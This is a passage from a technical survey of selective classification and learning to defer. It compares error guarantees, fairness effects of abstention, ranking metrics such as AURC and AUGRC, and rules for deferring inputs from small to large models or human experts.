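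Each candidate pair of thresholds must pass a statistical test in both classes, and the final rule answers every input that any passing pair would answer. Testing so many pairs would normally require a large correction for multiple testing. Rava and Gang avoid this by constructing, for each class, a single random process that stays above the test statistic of every pair that violates the limit. They can then calculate the probability that this process ever crosses the critical value, which covers all the violating pairs at once.

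Limiting both errors can greatly reduce coverage. Rava and Gang tested the method by predicting reoffending within two years, using records of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Limit on both errors | Left undecided by the new method | Left undecided by two forms of Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 40.9% and 42.8% |
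| 25% | 64.0% | 74.2% and 79.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% | 98.0% and 99.5% |

At the 20 per cent limit, the new method decided no cases in 570 of the 1,000 splits. By convention this counts as zero error, so a system can satisfy both limits without deciding any cases.

The guarantees differ in what they control, how firmly they control it and what they assume. In the table, "independent draws" means that calibration examples and future inputs come independently from one fixed distribution.

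| Work | What it controls on accepted inputs | How firmly | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Yaniv and Wiener | any mistake at all | with certainty | no label noise, true rule in the class |
| Wiener and El-Yaniv | any departure from the best rule in the class | with high probability | independent draws |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | selective risk | with high probability | independent draws |
| Angelopoulos | selective risk, apart from the stability term | on average | exchangeability |
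| Xu and colleagues, SCRC-T | expected loss of the label sets | on average | exchangeability |
| Xu and colleagues, SCRC-I | expected loss of the label sets | with high probability | independent draws |
| Rava and Gang | error within each true class | with high probability | independent draws within each class |

### Rejected inputs, changed data and neglected groups

None of these guarantees covers rejected inputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such inputs to human review or a more specialised model. Bounding the bank's system risk therefore requires separate evidence about its analysts.

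Most of the guarantees also lapse if the data change. If fraudsters adopt a new method, 300 correct answers on old payments are no evidence about the new ones. Rava and Gang's limits still hold if the proportions of the two classes change, for example if fraud doubles, provided that the payments within each class look the same as before. The noise-free theory tolerates more change because all surviving rules agree on an accepted input. A different mix of inputs can reduce coverage but cannot cause a mistake while the true labelling rule stays the same.

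A bound on the average error rate may give very little information about a rare class. N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, sorted microscope images of diatoms, the algae that biologists use to monitor fresh water, into 759 classes. They set their threshold by a simpler method than Geifman and El-Yaniv's search. The classifier accepted 66.2 per cent of the images, classified those very accurately, and left many rare species to experts. The calibration sample had 2,835 images, fewer than four per class on average. Even if the classifier got four out of four images of a species right, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate for that species would be 53 per cent, so a sample of this size could not certify most species individually.

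Abstention can also widen gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard networks on five data sets in which a misleading feature often accompanies the label, and treated each combination of label and feature as a group. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube. A network can learn to rely on the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still be waiting for treatment.

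Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the networks answered fewer inputs, but the groups with the lowest accuracy did not always benefit. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering half the inputs instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the second-worst. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the network identifies hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network answered fewer inputs. Results on the other three data sets were mixed.

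Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the network's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. A selective classifier rejects the inputs whose margins are closest to zero. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier rejects everything between −1 and 1.

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
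|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50 per cent and lowers it in a group that starts below. The same threshold can therefore help one group and harm another even when a guarantee on overall selective risk holds, because that guarantee concerns only the average.

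They also compared each selective classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across inputs without regard to group. The worst group would have done better with the hypothetical one. As a remedy, they trained the network to minimise its loss on the worst-served group, which made accuracy at full coverage more even across groups. With this training, lowering coverage improved accuracy for the worst groups as well, although small gaps remained on two data sets.

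This kind of training requires a group label for every training example, which developers often lack. Rava and Gang cite later methods that can, in some settings, limit errors among accepted predictions within protected groups. Unequal coverage is a separate problem, which Jones and colleagues left to future work. In a deferring system, it means that some groups depend on the expert much more than others.

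## How inputs are ranked and how the ranking is measured

The optimal selective classifier ranks inputs by their true risk r(x), but a real system has to use a score it can compute, and a poor score reduces the coverage the system can reach at a given overall risk.

### Where the score comes from

Softmax response, the highest probability in the network's final layer, requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, each time with a random part switched off, and uses the variation between outputs as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that started training from different random values. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes a related method that saves copies of a single network during training and scores each input by how much the copies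 disagree with the final network's label.

All of these methods use networks trained to answer every input. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead trained a network for a chosen coverage. They compare this to studying for an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, where the student must answer only five. The student may do better by studying only the five easiest topics.

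SelectiveNet has a shared body that turns an input into features, and three output sections, called heads, that read them:

- The prediction head f gives the label.
- The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system accepts the input if this number is high enough.
- The auxiliary head h also predicts the label, but only during training.

Training minimises

α · [ R̂ + λ · max(0, c − φ̂)² ] + (1 − α) · L_h

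Here c is the target coverage, φ̂ and R̂ are the coverage and selective risk on the training examples, and L_h is the auxiliary head's average loss on all of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32. If the target is 0.8 and coverage is 0.75, the penalty is 32 × 0.05² = 0.08. Coverage above the target carries no penalty, but it is discouraged because accepting harder examples raises R̂. Without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the examples before its body had learned useful features, and overfit to them.

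SelectiveNet's training needs a selection output that varies smoothly, so the output never fully accepts or rejects an example. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) objects that SelectiveNet therefore only weights its training examples and makes no real selections until it is in use. The paper proposes using a randomised yes-or-no choice during training instead.

Coverage on new data can also miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained for 70 per cent coverage accepted 77 per cent of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by setting the threshold at the score that 70 per cent of a set of unlabelled images reach. If the set has 5,000 images, the true coverage is within 2 percentage points of the target with 95 per cent confidence.

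After this correction, SelectiveNet usually made fewer mistakes than softmax response. At 90 per cent coverage on CIFAR-10, its error rate was 2.43 per cent, compared with 2.89 per cent for softmax response, or about 219 and 260 mistakes in 9,000 answers. At 70 per cent coverage the rates were 0.32 and 0.42 per cent, a difference of about seven mistakes. On photographs of house numbers at 95 per cent coverage, the two methods had equal error rates.

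Training for a particular coverage mattered less than the design suggests. At 80 per cent coverage, the network trained for 80 per cent had an error of 0.86 per cent, and the one trained for 90 per cent had an error of 0.79 per cent. Only larger mismatches between the training coverage and the coverage in use raised the error noticeably. So even the method most closely tied to a fixed selection rate can work at a somewhat different rate if the user moves the threshold.

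SelectiveNet also seems to learn little about how to classify the inputs it rejects. In plots of its internal features, rejected images from different categories are mixed together. This would matter for a system that has to compare the classifier's answer on those inputs with an expert's.

### How trained selectors compare with plain confidence

According to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), Deep Gamblers adds an extra class for abstention and ranks inputs by the probability of that class. Self-adaptive training also adds an extra class, and during training it uses a running average of the network's past predictions. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reports that its method has an error of 1.93 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 90 per cent coverage, compared with 2.19 for Deep Gamblers, 2.43 for SelectiveNet and 2.89 for softmax response.

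However, the self-adaptive network was also more accurate when it answered everything, with an error of 6.05 per cent against 6.79 for the network that produced the softmax scores. A better classifier can make fewer mistakes at every coverage without ranking its answers better. Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) removes this advantage by stopping each network's training once it reaches the accuracy of the worst one. The table gives the resulting selective accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

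| Coverage | Softmax response | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble | Saved copies | Ensemble with saved copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 90% | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| 80% | 83.1 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 |

Self-adaptive training gains less than a point over softmax response, while ensembles and saved copies gain about two points. The thesis also reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen mistake. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.865 for softmax response, 0.866 for self-adaptive training, 0.867 for Deep Gamblers and 0.880 for the ensemble. Even when a network has a trained selection output, ranking inputs by the classifier's own scores can work better than using that output.

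The better rankings are expensive. The ensembles had ten networks, and the settings for saved copies on CIFAR-100 list 1,600 of them.

### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area under it, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. Excess AURC, or E-AURC, is the AURC minus the value the same predictions would have if every correct one ranked above every mistake. The subtraction is meant to leave a measure of only the ranking.

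In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to averaging selective risk because its denominator changes with coverage. They instead use generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the total number of inputs, and call the area under its curve AUGRC.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and only its most confident and least confident ones are wrong. The selective risk is 1 if the system accepts only the most confident prediction, 1/2 if it accepts the top two, 1/9 if it accepts the top nine, and 2/10 if it accepts all ten.

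AURC = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.303

A perfect ranking would put the two mistakes in ninth and tenth place and have an AURC of 0.031, so the E-AURC is 0.272. The generalised risk is 1/10 for the first nine steps and 2/10 for the last, which gives an AUGRC of 0.11.

| Positions of the mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
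| 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.194 | 0.163 | 0.13 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.18 |

The classifier in the bottom row makes more mistakes than the one in the top row and has a lower AUROC, but its AURC and E-AURC are better. Confident mistakes have a large effect on AURC and E-AURC because at low coverage the classifier answers very few inputs, so each mistake is a large share of its answers. Among 10,000 predictions ranked from most to least confident, a mistake in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

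AUGRC avoids this reversal. For a large test set and the 0-1 loss,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

where a is the accuracy at full coverage. Raising either a or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. A Deep Gamblers network had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a network with Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. The worse AURC was due to a handful of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 mistakes, all made with very high confidence on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of thirteen scores on five of six data sets.

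Neither area is much use when the coverage is already known. At 30 per cent coverage, the first list has one mistake in three answers and the other two have none. At 60 per cent, the first list has the fewest mistakes. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure at a fixed operating point, and intend AUGRC for comparing methods in general.

### What keeps a ranking from being perfect

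Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real curves fall short of a perfect ranking. If a classifier gets a fraction a of all inputs right, its selective accuracy at coverage c can be at most

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

The selective classification gap is this bound minus the actual selective accuracy, and the area under this gap across all coverages is the E-AURC. For the CIFAR-100 networks above, a is 0.77, so the bound at 80 per cent coverage is 96.3 per cent. Softmax response falls 13.2 points short of the bound, and the ensemble falls 10.6 points short.

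Even an optimal ranking can leave a gap. In the example with four groups, the classifier is right on 79.5 per cent of inputs, so the bound on accuracy at 60 per cent coverage is 100 per cent. The optimal rule reaches only 90 per cent, because the information available to the system cannot separate right from wrong answers within a group.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- label noise, which even the Bayes classifier cannot avoid
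- model limits, which make the classifier worse than the Bayes classifier
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
- sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples
- imperfect training and shifts in the data

Their theorem that the first three terms add up to at least the true gap is false as printed. With two labels, their formula for model limits compares the probability of label 1 with the probability that the classifier is right, and these are equal whenever the classifier predicts label 1, even wrongly. Suppose every payment has a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent (label 1) and the classifier calls all of them fraudulent. At 10 per cent coverage, the bound is 100 per cent and the accuracy is 10 per cent, so the true gap is 90 points. The three terms add up to only 10 points, all from label noise.

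The theorem holds if the model-limits term is the classifier's excess error over the Bayes classifier. But label noise and model limits then add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so adding ranking error counts that error twice. Suppose a poor score in the four-group example accepts all of A and C and two fifths of B. Selective risk and the gap are both 15 per cent, but the theorem's terms add up to 20. Of the 15 points, 10 remain under the best ranking and the poor score adds the other 5. The five sources are a reasonable checklist of causes, but their sizes are not shares of the gap.

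Rabanser and Papernot's experiments vary the causes of the gap one at a time. On an artificial two-class problem, noisier labels and simpler models both widened the gap. Larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. The gap was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about. It also grew with more severe corruption of CIFAR-10 images, and on tissue scans for cancer detection when the test scans came from a different hospital.

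They also tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many subjects). The score was the probability of the answer's first token. For comparison, the table includes the expected E-AURC of a random order, which is −a · ln a.

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
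| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

Greater capacity does reduce the gap, as Rabanser and Papernot conclude, but the E-AURC of a random order falls about as much. The larger model therefore seems to get more answers right without separating its right answers from its wrong ones any better. Its inventors intended E-AURC to isolate the ranking, but it does not, as Traub and colleagues also note.

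On the quarter of MMLU questions with the least noise, the smaller model's E-AURC was 0.018, and on the noisiest quarter it was 0.316. A random order cannot have an expected E-AURC above 0.368, so the model's confidence did little to help rank the noisy questions. However, the split relied on agreement between people and language models, so it may partly have selected questions that such models get wrong.

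### When recalibration changes the order

A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80 per cent of the predictions to which it gives 80 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Developers often recalibrate a trained network by passing its confidence through a correcting function. If the same strictly increasing function is applied to every input, the ranking of the inputs stays the same, and so do the risk-coverage curve and every measure derived from it. Methods that round confidence into bins can make the ranking worse, because they give the same confidence to inputs that previously had different ones.

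Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides the network's raw outputs for all labels by one number T before turning them into probabilities. This can change the ranking of inputs only when there are three or more labels. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one input has raw outputs −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second input then ranks higher. Such swaps occur only when outputs are closely matched, and they have little effect overall. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made three networks better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training slightly improved both calibration and the gap, and ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most.

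Calibration helps more when the correction differs between inputs, as it would for the bank's network that understated the risk of only its fraud verdicts.

Rabanser and Papernot looked for errors of this kind by training a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the small network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. On CIFAR-10, the small network gained almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, but almost none over self-adaptive training or ensembles. On the car photographs, ensembles were the only method over which it gained little. These gains are changes since the first round of training, so a small gain does not rule out an advantage that was there from the start.

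### Who handles the rest

All these measures evaluate how a classifier ranks its own answers. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their framework "does not control how deferred inputs are handled", and they define the gap only for the 0-1 loss. AUGRC comes closest to what a deferring system needs, because generalised risk is coverage times selective risk, which is the first of the two products in the system risk. None of the measures includes the second product, which accounts for the experts, so the bank's classifier would get the same AURC, E-AURC and AUGRC with the weaker analysts as with the stronger ones.

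## Deferral with one expert: ranking by who errs less

A selective classifier can end up sending an expert exactly the inputs that the expert handles worst. The damage appears in the second part of the system risk:

system risk = φ · R + (1 − φ) · (R_e + β)

Here φ and R are coverage and selective risk as before, β is the expert's fee, and R_e is the expert's expected loss on the deferred inputs. At a fixed coverage, a selective classifier minimises only φ · R. The fee adds (1 − φ) · β whichever inputs the system defers. But R_e depends on which inputs are deferred, and selective classification leaves it out.

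In the example with four equally sized groups, suppose the system may pass a quarter of its inputs to expert 1, who charges nothing.

| Group deferred | Selective risk | Expert 1's error on that group | System error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.5% | – | 20.5% |
| A | 26.7% | 5% | 21.25% |
| B | 24.0% | 8% | 20.0% |
| C | 17.3% | 5% | 14.25% |
| D | 14.0% | 45% | 21.75% |

A selective classifier rejects D, where its own error rate is highest, and gets a selective risk of 14 per cent. But expert 1 errs even more often on D, so deferring D to it makes the whole system err on 21.75 per cent of inputs, more than with no expert at all. Deferring C instead lowers the system error to 14.25 per cent but raises the selective risk to 17.3 per cent, because the classifier has to answer D itself. Choosing between the two by selective risk would therefore lead to about 50 per cent more mistakes.

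### The difference rule

Let r_e(x) be the expert's expected loss on a particular input x, as r(x) is the classifier's. The deferral advantage is the difference:

Δ(x) = r(x) − r_e(x)

With it, the system risk becomes

system risk = E[ r(x) ] − E[ (Δ(x) − β) · (1 − g(x)) ]

The first term is the classifier's loss if it answered every input, and no deferral rule can change it. Deferring an input reduces the total by Δ(x) − β, so a good rule defers the inputs with the largest advantage.

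Suppose the system may defer at most a fraction b of its inputs. By the same swapping argument as for a coverage floor, the best rule defers inputs in order of decreasing advantage until it reaches b or runs out of inputs on which the expert is better. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved this for any fixed classifier and gave a formula for the threshold:

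t = the τ ≥ 0 that minimises τ · b + E[ max(Δ(x) − τ, 0) ]

With expert 1, the advantages in groups A to D are −3, 2, 25 and −5 percentage points. For b = 0.25, any τ from 0.02 to 0.25 minimises the expression, and a threshold in that range defers only group C. The minimum, 0.0625, is also the largest reduction in system risk that the cap allows, from 20.5 to 14.25 per cent.

Okati and colleagues describe the optimal rule as deterministic, which is true when few inputs tie at the threshold but not in general. If b were 0.40, their rule would still defer only C, because adding all of B would exceed the cap. A rule that also deferred three fifths of B, chosen at random, would lower the system error from 14.25 to 13.95 per cent. Ties cause the same complication with a coverage floor.

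The expert's expected loss has to be the average loss of the answers the expert might give, not the loss of the average answer. If a post's true severity is 3 and two moderators rate it 2 and 4, their average is exactly right, but whichever moderator receives the post will be off by one. Okati and colleagues prove that, under squared loss, replacing varying human answers with their average gives a biased estimate of the system risk.

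The expert may also know things that the classifier does not. For example, a bank's analyst might phone the customer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for this. The extra knowledge does not change the rule, because r_e(x) averages over whatever the analyst might learn about payments that look like x. The paper also lets the fee vary from input to input. Without a fee, its optimal system defers wherever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best classifier.

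A fee raises the bar. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study cascades, in which a cheap model handles every input first and passes some on to a more expensive one. If the second model costs c per call, their optimal rule defers where

P(second model right | x) − P(first model right | x) > c

which for the 0-1 loss is the same as Δ(x) > c. With a fee of 5 points, the four-group system defers only C. With a fee of 1 point, it defers B as well. A cap on deferral again implies a price: the 25 per cent cap has the same effect as any fee between 2 and 25 points.

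A cap on deferral is just a coverage floor under another name, and the optimal rule has the same form, with Δ(x) in place of r(x). For a single expert, then, the fixed selection rate that Mao and colleagues mention in their objection is no obstacle. The ranking by confidence is what fails. One can replace it with a ranking by advantage and keep the rest of the method, at least as far as the optimal rule is concerned. (The rule takes the classifier as given. Training the classifier for the inputs it will keep can lower the risk further.)

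### Deferral curves

A deferral curve plots the accuracy or error of the whole system against the deferral rate. The classifier answers everything at one end of the curve, and the expert answers everything at the other. All deferral rules for the same classifier and expert share these endpoints and differ only in between. The table gives the system error for expert 1.

| Deferral rate | By confidence | By deferral advantage | At random |
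|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 25% | 21.75% | 14.25% | 19.3% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 13.75% | 18.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 15.75% | 15.75% | 15.75% |

Deferring the least confident inputs is worse than deferring random inputs at a deferral rate of 25 per cent, but nearly as good as the best rule at 75 per cent. A comparison at one rate may therefore not hold at another.

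Even with the best ranking, deferring more inputs can raise the system's error, because the system eventually defers inputs that the classifier handles better than the expert. In selective classification, by contrast, rejecting more inputs never raises the selective risk if the ranking is optimal. The lowest system error in this example is 13.75 per cent, at a deferral rate of 50 per cent, and it is lower than the error of either the classifier or the expert alone.

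Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives an identity that connects these curves with AUROC, the measure of ranking introduced earlier. For two models and the 0-1 loss, the accuracy gained by deferring on a score instead of at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

Γ(first model) − Γ(second model), where Γ = p · (1 − p) · (AUROC − 1/2)

Here p is each model's accuracy, and AUROC measures how well the first model's confidence separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones. A score that predicts the first model's mistakes increases the gain, but by less if it also predicts the second model's mistakes.

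In the four-group example, the classifier's confidence has an AUROC of 0.757 for its own answers and 0.776 for those of expert 1, so it predicts the expert's mistakes slightly better than its own. The two terms are 4.2 and 3.7 points, so deferring by confidence gains only about half a point over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates. This weakness is not apparent from the 0.757 alone. Deferring by advantage gains 3 points.

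### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues state a lemma that if the first model's true probability of being right ranks all inputs in the same order as its lead over the second model, both scores produce the same deferral curve. Deferring by confidence is optimal in that case.

The simplest case is an expert with the same error rate q on every input. The advantage is then r(x) − q, so ranking inputs by advantage gives the same order as ranking them by r(x). Chow's rule is an example of this case. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe learning to reject as deferral to a second model that is always right, which makes q zero. If deferring also carries a constant fee β, it is equivalent to rejecting at a cost of ε = q + β.

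Ranking inputs by the classifier's risk can also give the right order when the expert's error rate varies. If the expert's risk is always half the classifier's, the expert's advantage (the classifier's risk minus the expert's) is also half the classifier's risk, so the order is the same. Inputs that are hard for the classifier can be hard for the expert too, as long as the expert's risk rises more slowly. If it rises faster, say by 1.5 points for every point of the classifier's, the order reverses, and the inputs the classifier is least confident about are the worst ones to send to the expert.

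Expert 2 in the example has error rates of 20, 20, 20 and 10 per cent in groups A to D, which gives advantages of −18, −10, 10 and 30 points over the classifier. These advantages rise in the same order as the classifier's own risk. Deferring D to expert 2 lowers the system error from 20.5 to 13 per cent, the lowest possible at that deferral rate. Ranking by the classifier's confidence therefore leads to the best choice for expert 2 at a rate where it leads to the worst for expert 1, and testing the classifier alone cannot show which case applies.

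The right order is not enough to determine where to stop deferring. With expert 2, the error is 10.5 per cent if the system defers C and D, but 13 per cent if it also defers B. Someone has to know roughly how good the expert is to see that deferring less than the cap allows would be better.

### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues predicted three situations in which confidence should fail, and built each of them from pairs of image classifiers.

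| Situation | First model | Second model | What they varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | MobileNet V2, trained on all ImageNet categories | EfficientNet B0, trained on every dog image and a share of the rest | the share of non-dog images |
| Noisy labels | ResNet 8 | ResNet 14 | how many of the 100 CIFAR-100 categories had random training labels: 0, 10 or 25 |
| Shifted data | ResNet 8 | ResNet 56 | how many categories had 500 training images (100, 50 or 25), with 50 images for each of the others |

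The specialist test first compared plain confidence with relative confidence, which is the second model's confidence minus the first's. Relative confidence gained little when the second model had been trained on all the non-dog images, but the gains were large when it had been trained on only 4 or 2 per cent of them. The first model's confidence did not reflect the second model's specialisation in dogs, so deferring on that basis sent the specialist images of other things that it was even less likely than the first model to recognise.

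Relative confidence is impractical because computing it requires running the second, more compute-intensive model on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate how the two models compare, using only the first model's output probabilities. One version, Diff-01, learns to predict 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. When the second model is a specialist, these trained scores also beat confidence, most clearly at low deferral rates.

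With noisy labels, both models can do no better than chance on the affected images. Confidence on those images is low, so a confidence rule defers them and gains nothing. The trained scores did better over a wide range of deferral rates because they could learn not to defer such images. In the shifted data, the larger network was more accurate on the rare categories. Diff-01 learned this, and its advantage over confidence grew as more categories became rare.

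In all three situations, confidence had little or no disadvantage in the unaltered version of the test. Jitkrittum and colleagues name two conditions under which a trained score should not help. First, if nothing in the first model's output predicts where the second model fails, the best available estimate of the second model's error rate is a constant, so ranking by advantage reduces to ranking by confidence. Second, if the second model's probabilities match the true posterior, its confidence estimates the same quantity that a good first model already provides.

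A trained score can overfit. With a second model trained on 8 per cent of the non-dog images, Diff-01 fitted its training examples well but failed to generalise to new ones, even though its network had hidden layers of just 64 and 16 units.

These networks were small even in 2023, but researchers still use the design. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) repeated the three kinds of test on CIFAR-100 and on medical images in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, with 11 runs each. On clean data, the methods they compared performed similarly. When the second model was a specialist, confidence did extremely badly on skin images. Diff-01 did well there, though its results varied a lot between runs, but it failed badly on tissue images with a specialist. So a trained comparison is not automatically safer than plain confidence. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data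 Perturbations* (2026) still describes the reliability of confidence-based routing under shifted data as largely unexplored.

### Language models that find the same questions hard

Most recent work on cascades uses language models, with a small model passing questions to a larger one. The larger model is usually a stronger generalist, which ought to favour deferring based on the small model's confidence, but the two models tend to get the same questions wrong.

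Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested Google's Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They had the small model answer each problem ten times and measured its uncertainty by how much its answers disagreed. This predicted the small model's mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.871. It predicted less well the cases that matter to a cascade, where the small model was wrong and the large one right, with an AUROC of 0.734.

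Both models get easy problems right and very hard ones wrong, so deferral helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues checked this with a crude measure of difficulty, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. It somewhat predicted the small model's mistakes (AUROC 0.649), but barely predicted which of them the large model would correct (0.522).

Confidence still worked rather well. The small model alone got 37.2 per cent of the problems right and the large one 48.4. Deferring the most uncertain 56 per cent of problems to the large model gave 52.8 per cent, better than using the large model for every problem and better than the 43.5 per cent from random deferral. The small model had got 86.5 per cent of the deferred problems wrong. The paper's figures imply that the large model corrected about 32 per cent of the deferred problems and that deferral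 did not help on about 54 per cent, because both models failed.

Asking the small model ten times also costs money. Pishehvar and colleagues assumed that one answer from the large model costs 12 times as much as one from the small model. At that ratio, the cascade cost 39 per cent more than using the large model for everything. With five answers per problem instead of ten, some settings were cheaper and at least as accurate.

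Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better measure of confidence would solve the problem in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*. They sampled many answers from both models to estimate the true probabilities closely, then deferred the questions that the weak model was most likely to get wrong. No confidence score can describe the weak model's chance of error better than its true probability of being wrong. Yet this method did worse than scores that compare the two models at deferral rates up to 40 per cent, and slightly better at very high rates.

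Their own score needs no correct answers at all:

P(strong model disagrees with the weak answer) − P(strong model disagrees with itself)

The second probability is the chance that two separate answers from the strong model to the same question differ. Suppose the strong model answers 12 in 90 per cent of attempts and 15 in the rest, and the weak model answered 15. The strong model's answer differs from the weak model's 90 per cent of the time, and two of its own answers differ 18 per cent of the time, so the score is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72 and the system defers. If the strong model is instead only guessing, with its answers spread evenly over ten numbers including 15, both probabilities are 90 per cent and the score is zero.

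The score equals the true deferral advantage if the strong model's answers have the same distribution as the correct answer. Its accuracy therefore depends on the strong model's accuracy, and a question that model consistently gets wrong looks like a very good one to defer. In practice, two small predictors trained on past answers estimate both probabilities, so the strong model does not have to answer before the deferral decision.

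The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, when the system defers a quarter of the inputs after a single answer from the weak model. The tasks are mathematics, database queries and programming.

| Score used to defer | MATH-500 | Spider | AceCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| no deferral | 38.0 | 49.9 | 44.7 |
| uncertainty over the weak model's words | 48.9 | 57.7 | 51.8 |
| predictor trained on the weak model's mistakes | 48.7 | 62.3 | 51.7 |
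| disagreement between the models | 49.1 | 62.6 | 53.5 |
| the same, minus the strong model's disagreement with itself | 54.0 | 62.8 | 53.5 |

The full comparison gains about 5 points over the other scores on mathematics, but on database queries it is only half a point ahead of the predictor trained on mistakes. The advantage on mathematics also shrinks if the weak model answers each question 16 times and uses the agreement among its answers as confidence. Accuracy is then 60.6 per cent with agreement and 60.9 with the comparison, and when half of the questions are deferred, agreement is ahead by 70.0 to 69.1. On the other two tasks, where it is hard to tell whether two differently written answers are equivalent, agreement does worse than the comparison.

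### Does it pay to learn the comparison?

Bouchard's experiments allow a cleaner test, because two of his scores use the same information and differ only in what he trained them to predict. One predicts whether the current model is right, and the other predicts the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one, as Diff-01 does. He chose models from a pool of eight, under many budgets. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, of a two-model cascade over the best single model within the same budget.

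| Benchmark | Best of five plain confidence scores | Trained on the current model's correctness | Trained on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.50 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 2.81 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

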